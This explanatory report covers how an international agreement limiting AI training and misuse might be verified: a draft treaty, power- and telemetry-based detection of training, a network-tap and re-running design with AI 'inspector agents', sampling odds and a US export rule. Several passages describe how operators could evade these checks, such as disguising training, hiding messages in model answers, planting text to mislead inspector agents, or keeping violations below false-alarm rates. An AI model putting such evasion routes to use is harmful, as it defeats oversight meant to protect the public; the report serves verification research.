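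Challenge inspections may become harder to request the longer states go without using them. A first request after almost thirty years would look like a grave accusation, even if the requesting state only wanted to clear up a doubt. The threat of one may still make some governments more careful, but a government planning to cheat can also see that no challenge inspection has ever taken place.

### What the case means for routine inspections

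Syria had a state weapons programme, and the finds of May 2026 came from locations that the old government had never declared. Random selection among declared industrial sites could not have picked them. The case is therefore little evidence of whether routine inspectors would notice a nerve agent at an ordinary pesticide plant. But it shows that a state can pass every check on the sites it declares and still have weapons somewhere else. A rule that relied on companies or governments to declare their data centres would have the same weakness.

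Syria's violations were also unusually visible. Its forces used chemical weapons repeatedly. The attacks gave investigators evidence from victims, witnesses and munition fragments, and gave other governments a strong reason to keep questioning Syria's declaration. A state that built a secret stockpile and never used it would leave far less evidence, and inspectors might have no reason to doubt its declaration.

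## A proposed treaty that bans large training runs but allows inference

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would make states declare their AI data centres, much as the CWC makes them declare chemical plants. They believe that superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction, and they want to delay its development, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text with a commentary. The researchers acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. The draft restricts training tightly but leaves most inference alone, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference on chips that can do both.

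### Limits on training and a register of chips

| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model ("post-training") above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

The general ban starts at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would have stopped OpenAI from training gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower limit for further training is aimed at models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of their developers had published the weights. No treaty could stop people from running the published models, but this one would forbid large changes to them.

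For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.

A state would also have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. It would have 120 days to register each cluster's location, chips and connections, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

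The limit of 16 chips makes sense for training because 16 H100s running at half their rated speed need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Larger undeclared clusters are a bigger problem. About 490 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed can perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A secret cluster big enough for a banned run could therefore be too small for outsiders to find. The country's own authorities could look for it through sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, but they would have no reason to if the government was hiding it.

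Other countries could then request a challenge inspection, but the accused state might be able to block it more easily than under the CWC, which gives the accused state no vote. The United States and China would form the treaty's Executive Council, which would approve these inspections and act only by consensus, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a simple majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection.

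### What the treaty permits and requires for inference

The treaty sets no ceiling on inference. It defines a training run as a computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so users could still let a model reason for longer or run many copies of it. The commentary cites existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use. A model trained within the limits could also make up for part of its disadvantage with extra inference, as Ruiloba Portilla found.

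The treaty's main limit on what inference may be used for is a ban on certain AI research, such as work on much more efficient training methods. The ban presumably also covers research done by an AI model. Scher and colleagues concede that such work would be much harder to detect than the training of a new model. They accepted this gap because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to developing superintelligence. If a model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, they write, controls would have to cover inference too and would be more invasive. Their assessment is now more than a year old, and it predates both the model behind the enzyme search and the one that completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network.

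Small clusters are another gap. Sixteen H100s can stay outside the monitored facilities because they are too slow for a banned training run, but they can do a lot of inference. The largest budget in the institute's published tests of cyberattacks was 100 million tokens. At 40 percent of their rated speed, with a model that uses 300 billion parameters per token, the sixteen chips could process that many tokens about 18 times a day.

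Declared clusters would have to accept continuous checks whatever they were running. These could involve inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. Operators might also have to declare each job and let inspectors rerun some of them to check the declarations. If the technical body still couldn't get enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. A company could therefore keep serving its customers only if inspectors had a reliable way to rule out training. The register of chips can't provide this because it records where the chips are, not what they are running.

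The technical body could also slow the links between groups of chips, which would make training impractical but leave inference possible. Inspectors would then need to check that nobody had replaced the cables. Scher and colleagues think hardware secure enough for remote monitoring is two to five years away, and they expect inspectors to need continuous access to the chips until then.

### Looking for the rhythm of training in a site's power use

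Large training runs have a rhythm. The chips calculate together at high power, then draw about 30 percent less while they exchange results, and they repeat this cycle roughly once a second. Chips doing inference handle a changing mix of requests, so their power use also varies but usually has no steady beat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose to detect the difference with a meter on a site's incoming power cable. Their method works as follows:

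1. The meter records the site's power use for five minutes.
2. A program cuts the recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each. In each piece, it measures how strongly the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It compares the strength of each frequency with the median for that piece and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio. A frequency at the median gets 0, and one 2.7 times as strong gets about 1.
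4. It picks one frequency from each piece so as to get the highest total, but subtracts a point for every step up or down between one piece and the next. This lets it follow a rhythm that gradually speeds up or slows down, while making it costly to jump between random peaks.
5. It divides the total by 36 and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that only 1 percent of recordings without a large training run exceed it.

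The threshold was about 0.91, so a perfectly steady rhythm would trigger the alarm if it was about 2.5 times as strong as the median. Sonar operators and astronomers searching for gravitational waves use the same technique to follow faint signals that drift.

When the training was not disguised, the program detected every simulated run whose rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96 percent of those whose rhythm drifted most. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. It also fell to about a third when each reading was an average over a whole second, because averaging smooths out a rhythm that repeats about once a second.

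These detection rates all come from simulated data. The researchers generated the training recordings with an existing model based on published measurements of chips and data centres. They had to build the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. This is a serious weakness, because the false-alarm rate depends on how real inference behaves. Some legitimate inference may also have a regular rhythm, for example when chips work through a large batch of test questions in step. The method also covers only training in which the chips synchronise regularly, and the researchers did not test it on other kinds.

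A site's total electricity use provides a separate check. The same three researchers' *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates the maximum amount of hidden computing a site could have done, based on the energy that every operation uses. The calculation could clear a site that used very little electricity. A busy inference site is harder to clear because it uses enough power for either training or inference, and Kimpson and colleagues describe the calculated limit as weak against an operator who is trying to cheat.

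### Reading the chips' own counters

Chips already record much of what an inspector would want to know. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They expect these readings to differ between training and inference because training takes about three times as much computation per token. Rahman works at MIRI, whose proposed treaty depends on telling the two apart.

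They ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining, though a table in the paper lists only 16 in this last group. They disguised 59 of the training workloads. The runs took about 117 chip-hours and used nine models of chip, on hardware ranging from a laptop's graphics card to servers with eight data-centre chips.

The researchers divided the readings into 30-second windows and summarised each one with figures such as its average power and how regularly the power rose and fell. They then built a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of checks to the figures to classify the window as containing training or not, and the forest combines the results. They tested the forest on runs that had not been used to build it.

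The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of time windows correctly and detected 98.9 percent of those that contained training. It also worked well on chip models that weren't in its examples. But it wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the windows without training. If those errors were spread evenly, a chip running only inference would trigger a false alarm about every 16 minutes. The errors probably cluster in a few unusual workloads, and an inspector could require stronger evidence before acting, though this would mean missing some training.

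This study used real chips, so its results are more reliable than the simulated ones, but they still depend on the readings being genuine. The operator normally controls the software that collects the readings, so a dishonest operator could send false figures. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need protected counters, signed readings and monitoring software that the operator can't replace.

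### Probes on the power cable

An inspector can measure a chip's power supply from outside instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip as it trained or ran 17 open-weight models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program classified each recording as AI or non-AI work, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its training data.

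Training was easiest to recognise by the drop in current when the chip updated the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't have. The chip draws less current during this step because it is limited by how fast it can move data to and from memory. The operator can't forge the probe's readings with software, because the inspector owns the probe. But somebody has to install a probe on each chip and protect it, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require continuous monitoring on site.

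These methods all look for signs of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tests whether a chip is doing only what its operator declared. Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 while it generated tokens, read prompts and stood idle, and a program learned the pattern of each activity. The program then checked the current in five-second windows, each starting one second after the last, and raised an alarm if three out of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar.

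The program caught all 188 bouts of training that Kimpson mixed in with the inference, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, a rate that would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year on a single chip. The chip was busy for only half an hour of that time, so the rate for a busy chip is very uncertain.

An alarm under this method means that the chip is doing undeclared work, which may not be training. The program was in alarm almost all the time when the chip did undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions and may have an innocent explanation. The operator has to let inspectors record every kind of work it wants to do. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the program flagged all of it as unfamiliar. The test used one chip and a model with only 168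 million parameters. A company that serves dozens of large models would need many more recordings.

Disguising training generally lowers the detection rate and uses some of the operator's compute. No one yet knows how large either effect would be in a real data centre with thousands of chips.

### False alarms across 1,000 sites

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when inspectors monitor many sites continuously. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings. If 1 percent of them set off a false alarm, a compliant site would have nearly three a day.

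Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the recordings. For each one, they calculate p, the share of 5,000 simulated recordings without a large training run that scored at least as high. They multiply together the factors 1 / (2√p) as the day goes on and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A recording with p at 1 percent gives a factor of 5, so five of them in a row give 3,125 and set off the alarm after 25 minutes. A typical recording, with p at 50 percent, gives a factor of 0.71 and lowers the product. In theory, a site with no large training run has at most a 0.1 percent chance of ever setting off the alarm. A simulation of 2,000 days at such sites produced three false alarms.

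The table shows what to expect from 1,000 honest sites in a year.

| How inspectors use the meter | Calculation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every five-minute alarm | 1,000 × 365 × 288 × 1% | About 1,050,000 |
| Start a new combined test every day | 1,000 × 365 × 0.1% | About 365 |
| Run one combined test without restarting | 1,000 × 0.1% | At most about 1 in total |

A single test for the whole year can be slow to detect training that starts after a long period of honest inference. Typical recordings lower the product, so a site that had done honest inference for a year would have an extremely low one. If it then started training openly, the product would take about 20 days to reach 1,000. Starting a new test every day avoids this delay but produces about 365 false alarms a year.

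That is more than the 200 industrial inspections that the OPCW carried out in 2024. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would often be on site already and could resolve many alarms by checking the operator's records. They could also act only when the same site set off two alarms in one week. They would then expect about one false case a year, because a compliant site rarely has two random alarms so close together. A long training run, however, would probably set off an alarm day after day.

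This calculation assumes that false alarms are random and independent. A site that runs the same rhythmic batch of inference every night could set off an alarm every night, and inspectors would have to learn to recognise its normal pattern. The treaty could also cover far more than 1,000 sites, since it applies even to clusters of just over 16 chips. To reduce the number of sites, the treaty's technical body could order states to move their chips into fewer buildings.

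### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model has to generate answers, which is inference, before the developer can reward the good ones. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so a developer that generates more than three tokens for every one it trains on spends most of its reinforcement learning compute on inference.

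The treaty's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, so the compute used to generate answers during that training presumably counts towards the limits. It would be hard to apply that definition with a power meter. If the chips spend long periods generating answers between updates, most of a power recording will look like inference. A developer can also generate the answers on one group of chips and update the parameters on another, so a meter on the first group would record only inference. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson recorded simpler kinds of training, so their results provide little evidence about such cases.

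*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these methods work only as long as training and inference look different at the hardware level. If developers keep combining the two, the distinction may no longer be a reliable basis for rules.

### What the methods can't show

With a well-tested meter, a long period without alarms would be good evidence that a site was not doing ordinary, synchronised large-scale training. That evidence would be valuable for a treaty whose main aim is to stop anyone from building stronger models, but much less useful for a rule against using an existing model to develop a weapon.

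None of these methods involves examining the content of the work. Rahman and Tajdari present this as an advantage, because a company can prove that it isn't training without revealing its models or its customers' data. But a site could pass all of these checks, including Kimpson's, and still use its model for something harmful. To learn what the inference was for, inspectors would need to read the requests and answers, or have a trustworthy way to check records of them.

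## A design for checking what a data centre's chips were used for

No company or government wants to show a rival the requests and answers that its models handle. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way for one state to check random samples of another state's computing while the text stays inside the data centre. Cankaya works at MIRI, the institute behind the proposed treaty, and published the paper in June as a draft for other researchers to criticise.

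The draft imagines an agreement, for instance between the United States and China, that lists approved models and banned uses. The banned uses might include fraud, covert influence campaigns and help with chemical or biological weapons. Each country would inspect the other's data centres. Cankaya assumes that the government and companies that run the chips may conspire to cheat, and that the inspecting government may try to steal models and customer data. Neither side will trust the other's electronics. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build devices that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

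### One batch of requests, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose that chips in a monitored data centre answer a batch of 64 requests together. In Cankaya's design, the check works as follows:

1. The requests and answers travel over cables that each have a network tap, a device that copies the traffic. The tap has no software and can't interpret what it copies.
2. The tap calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of each group of data packets. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data, or find other data with the same hash.
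3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre, and a glass splitter sends a copy to each side. The inspectors receive nothing else. The operator keeps the full text, writes a log of what each stretch of traffic was, and recalculates the hashes to make sure that the tap sent out no secrets.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and send their choice in over a one-way link. The operator must then bring the matching data to an isolated room on the site.
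5. The room holds at least three sets of computers. The operator's country trusts one, the inspecting country another, and a third party the last. Each set confirms that the data match the hashes, runs the batch again on the declared model, compares the answers and screens the text for banned uses.
6. If the computers agree, a result leaves the room in a format that both sides have fixed in advance. Normally it only confirms that the batch was in order. After a violation it could also identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

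The operator can't rewrite the record after learning which batch the inspectors want, because the new version wouldn't match the hash. An operator who can't produce the data fails the check.

The fast chips that re-run the work can come from anyone. A small, trusted computer gives them the requests but withholds the operator's answers, so they can match those answers only by doing the computation. Both sides do have to trust the glass splitters, but these contain no electronics, and either side can examine them under a microscope.

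### Why a false account would fail

Cankaya considers it hardest to detect when an approved model is used for a banned purpose. The chips run an approved model at normal power, so the meters and counters described earlier would show nothing unusual. The new design could detect this violation because its evidence includes the text of requests and answers.

An operator might use an approved model to plan the production of a nerve agent. If inspectors call up that batch and the operator hands over the real requests, the screening software can read them. Harmless substitutes would not match the hashes. Re-running the batch also shows whether the declared model produced the answers, so the operator can't pass off the results of other work as replies to customers. The system should also catch unapproved models and secret training runs if their results have to leave through a monitored cable.

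Inspectors can also recheck old batches with better software for as long as the operator has to keep the data, so an operator who cheats would have to avoid detection by future software as well.

### The chance of being caught

Inspectors can get by with samples if the other side cares about staying hidden. Cankaya borrows this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who describe a "covert adversary" that cheats only when it is unlikely to be noticed. Such an adversary is deterred when

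chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a government would lose ten times as much from exposure as it hopes to gain by cheating, a detection chance of just over 10 percent is enough to deter it. But nobody can measure these losses and gains well. A government that expects a decisive military advantage, or doubts that anyone would punish it, might cheat even if it is likely to be caught.

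The sampling formula used earlier for chemical plants gives the chance of detection. If 0.1 percent of batches break the rules, 3,000 random checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95 percent. The total number of batches hardly matters, so a huge data centre needs about as many checks as a medium-sized one. The first two columns of probabilities below come from Cankaya's draft, and the last applies the same formula to a much smaller violation.

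| Random checks | 1% of batches break the rules | 0.1% break the rules | 0.0006% break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 2% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% | 6% |

The last column matters because a tiny share of a large site's work can be a serious project. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day, each about 2,000 tokens long. A banned share of 0.1 percent would be 17 million requests a day. Anthropic's enzyme search used 215.6 million tokens, equal to about 105,000 such requests, or 0.0006 percent of the fleet's daily work. If someone ran a toxin search of the same size in its own batches, 3,000 checks would have about a 2 percent chance of finding it. To deter the search at those odds, the loss from exposure would have to be more than 50 times the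 gain. Inspectors would need about 480,000 checks to raise the chance to 95 percent.

Detection is much more likely at a smaller site. With 1,000 chips, the same search would take up about 0.12 percent of a day's work, and 3,000 checks would have a 98 percent chance of finding it. Random sampling is therefore good at showing that a data centre isn't doing a substantial amount of banned work, but poor at finding one small project among billions of ordinary requests.

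### Running a model again and getting the same answer

A model can give different answers to the same request because chips round their results. If a chip kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 would give 1,000, since each step rounds back down. Adding the two fours first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of the additions on a real chip depends partly on how many requests it is handling at the time. A tiny difference can change which of two equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts.

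Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates small differences between the operator's output and the checker's. Models normally use random numbers to pick among likely tokens, so the operator and the checker first agree on the seed, the number that generates them. The checker then feeds the operator's whole answer through the model and works out which token it would have picked at each point. More than 98 percent of the tokens match, and where they don't, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Within 300 tokens, they could reliably tell if a provider had secretly replaced a model with a cheaper, heavily compressed version. The remaining differences give a dishonest operator some room to hide information in the answers.

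*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, aims for an exact match. The operator records the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divides the model among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of an AI chip. It reproduced the calculations of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on four types of Nvidia chip. In one test, all 71 million intermediate values matched.

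The program doesn't yet cover "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Several gave identical results when Cankaya ran them repeatedly on the same hardware, but Kimi-K2-Thinking did not, because part of its software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. The work also leaves out training and chips from other manufacturers.

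A commenter on the LessWrong version of the draft objected that requiring exact repetition would force operators to freeze all their software, since one update could change the results. Cankaya replied that common inference programs already give repeatable results under fixed conditions, and that developers want this anyway because it makes training more stable. The commenter accepted the point for inference but not for training. Demand from ordinary customers may also help. *LLM-42* (2026), a proposal for repeatable inference, describes users asking for it.

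### What the re-running would cost

Checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. A single H100 at 40 percent of its rated speed could do that in 80 minutes.

Imitating the chip on ordinary processors takes longer. Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic alone would occupy three large processors for a day, or 275 for ten times as many checks on much longer texts, and that imitating the chip would multiply these numbers by at least ten. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, reports one expert's estimate that imitating AI chips costs about 10,000 times as much as using them. At that ratio, the 3,200 checks would cost as much as running 560 H100s for a day. That is 0.3 percent of a fleet of 200,000 chips, within Cankaya's target of less than 1 percent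 of the cost of the monitored hardware. At a site with 1,000 chips, it would be more than half the fleet, so inspectors would have to re-run the work on real AI chips.

A zero-knowledge proof could eventually make the isolated room unnecessary by letting the operator prove mathematically that a given model produced a given answer, without revealing the text or the model's parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that checking such a proof for Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from 2023, took 46 seconds. The operator's work took almost 14 hours for a single inference, nearly all of it spent on a version of the calculation that the proof could use. Cankaya treats such proofs as a fallback. They would show whether the operator did the declared work, but a person or a machine would still have to judge its purpose.

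### Judging the purpose and handling false alarms

Checking whether a model is on an approved list is simple, but deciding whether a conversation about toxic enzymes is for medicine or a weapons programme takes judgement. There would also be too many batches for people to read. Cankaya therefore proposes "inspector agents", AI models that read the text inside the isolated room and report only a verdict.

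There is little evidence that such agents work. The draft cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, whose agent used readings such as power and temperature to tell training from inference and to classify models by size. That is much easier than judging purpose. In another protocol, Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits what it can leak but doesn't improve its judgement. An operator could also plant text in a request to mislead the agent. And a weapons project may consist of many requests that each look harmless, so even a person reading a random batch might find nothing suspicious.

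False alarms are as much of a problem as missed violations. If an agent wrongly flagged one harmless batch in 1,000, a compliant site with 3,000 checks a day would have three false alarms daily, or about 1,100 a year. A site where 0.1 percent of batches broke the rules would have about six alarms a day, half of them false. The LessWrong commenter who had objected to exact repetition also argued that a cheating site could keep its violations no more frequent than the usual false alarms and wait for inspectors to stop taking alarms seriously.

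Faults cause the same difficulty. If a re-run doesn't match, the operator may have lied, but a chip may also have failed or someone may have logged the wrong software version. Cankaya warns that a cheat could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, while an inspecting state that treated every mismatch as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The draft calls for tests to find the typical errors beforehand and for an agreed series of steps that ends in a clear finding of error or malice, but doesn't specify the steps. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate the particular case, demand more intrusive checks, and finally have the cluster paused or impose partial penalties.

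### Guards, cables and small sites

The hashes prove little if data can leave the building by another route. Inspectors would have to continuously monitor who enters and what equipment they touch, as well as the taps' cables and the outer perimeter. They would also use sensors to detect radio and sound signals from the servers, and occasionally remove random components for examination. Cankaya accepts that a determined operator could still leak some data, and aims to keep the leak too slow to be useful.

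The tap needs similar protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that overwrites the spare fields in data packets and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the fields nor the timing can carry a hidden message. Both sides contribute to any random values the device needs, and neither can control the result. The device doesn't deal with messages hidden in the model's answers, which Cankaya and colleagues consider the largest remaining gap. Exact re-running would help to close that gap.

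The operator also worries about leaks from the isolated room, where its models and customer data sit alongside the other side's computers. Even a few leaked bits could matter. The room may need only three server racks, so guarding it closely is practical at one large site.

Inspectors can learn as much about the total from 15 checks at each of 200 sites with 1,000 chips as from 3,000 checks at one site with 200,000. But small sites are harder to cover because each needs its own taps, sensors and guards, and either its own isolated room or a safe way to send its most sensitive data to a shared one. The draft leaves that choice open. Since inference runs well on scattered chips, the fixed costs of each site could determine how much of it inspectors cover.

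### Six ways to check, and the size of what they check

Baker and colleagues recommend several independent methods, which they call layers, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of the work they do | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and fixing them may mean replacing the chips |
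| Network taps | Devices copy data between chips for comparison with the declared work | The most thorough versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Inspectors compare power use and similar readings with the declared work, and re-run parts of it | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
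| National intelligence | Governments use agents, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Cankaya's design combines taps with re-running and doesn't rely on the chips' security features. Those features offer the most direct view of what a chip does. The UK AI Security Institute has already used some of them to test AI models confidentially, in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the features need more research before governments can rely on them to check what AI chips are running.

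Whatever the method, Baker and colleagues say that inspectors have to establish four things:

- The operator really did the work that it declared.
- That work complied with the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large hidden data centres.

A cheat will look for whichever of these the inspectors check least well. In Cankaya's design, re-running checks the accuracy of declarations, the inspector agents check compliance, and the taps check for undeclared work at known sites. The design does not check for hidden data centres.

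Baker and colleagues also limit their claims to large-scale computing, which they define as the work of thousands of advanced AI chips over several months. Even 1,000 chips running for two months provide 1.4 million chip-hours, more than 100 times what Anthropic allowed for its protein designs. Their conclusion that states could eventually verify compliance therefore doesn't cover a project as small as the protein design work. They chose the limit partly to keep inspectors out of small businesses and people's homes, and they concede that a leading model may be dangerous even when few chips run it. They think taps and chip security features might work for small projects, but sensors probably wouldn't, because a small job would fall within their margin of error. A small project also has few staff who could report it.

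### Looking for undeclared chips

A government could comply at every monitored site and run its weapons research somewhere else, as Syria did with its chemical weapons. A commenter pointed out that the design fails if a state can build data centres in secret. Cankaya agreed that this problem was very important but had left it out of the draft because it seemed more political than technical.

Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would visit random samples to confirm that the chips were at their recorded locations. Tracking is easier for new chips than for the millions already in use, whose history inspectors would have to reconstruct. Satellite images, suppliers' records and visits to suspicious buildings could help, although a government might hide a data centre underground or underwater. Only a few companies know how to build underwater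 data centres, so hiding one there would involve more people who could reveal it.

Tracking could also detect many small clusters that together make up a large one. It is less promising for a single small cluster, because Baker and colleagues suggest that owners of small quantities of chips could be exempt. The 260 or so chips that could have done Anthropic's protein work in two days might be few enough to be exempt.

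### What exists in late 2026

Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing. They thought verification would become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. States would have to install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build a facility, verified by both sides, for confidential checks. The estimate allows for some unfavourable conditions, such as developers training large models across many small data centres and militaries using AI for secret work, but it depends on technology that nobody had built.

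Since then, researchers have made more progress with software than with hardware.

| Part of the system | State of development |
|---|---|
| Re-running with small differences | Karvonen and colleagues published a free tool for vLLM, a widely used inference program, and tried the method on commercial providers of a small Llama model |
| Exact re-running | Cankaya's program works for one small model |
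| Network taps | Stock exchanges already use ordinary taps, but the version for rival states exists only as a design and a slow software simulation |
| Isolated room | A design; nuclear researchers have built simpler systems that examine warhead data and release only a yes or no |
| Inspector agents | Early demonstrations on easier tasks |

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, with as little as one server, one tap and one computer for checking. Security specialists would then have to try to defeat the tap, and the designers would have to show that it works at the speed of a real data centre's cables, which is more than 2,000 times the speed of their simulation.

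Funding has been scarce. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of monitoring devices, and $2 million to $10 million that a funder announced in 2025 for related hardware. At $30,000 per H100, the price they use elsewhere, the 2024 grants would have bought fewer than 140 chips.

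## The US rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies

Governments can put duties on data-centre operators without waiting for network taps and isolated rooms. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has restricted how much computing power foreign data centres can supply to Chinese companies from chips that use US technology. Operators must identify their customers, but nobody has to read the customers' requests.

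In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export office, reminded exporters that US law required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world. But the bureau had decided in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy without a licence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that huge Malaysian data centres had become a key source of computing for China's leading AI companies.

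### Which chips and data centres the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect while the public could still comment on it. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site will give "a significant volume of computing power" to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes those companies' foreign subsidiaries, because the rule is based on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

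Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
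|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", which operate as one system by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. A cloud company that moves jobs freely between three sites would probably have to count them together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

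The rule is less clear about whose chips count towards the total. Its introduction refers in one place to "companies" and in another to "an entity", and the two law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each at the same site would exceed the threshold if it covers all of the site's Chinese customers together, but not if it applies to each customer separately.

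The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because Commerce considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Shipments to American companies' data centres in these countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

### What operators must know about their customers

A licence can be required even after the chips have been sold. If a data centre bought its chips to serve Japanese customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company, the change of use counts as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence. The rule regulates the chips and what their holder uses them for, so part of the 2009 position remains in place. News summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe the rule less precisely, as treating remote access as an export.

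Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. An operator that rents 1,000 chips to a new company in Singapore without asking who owns it would be taking a risk. Parties to a controlled transaction must generally keep their records for five years.

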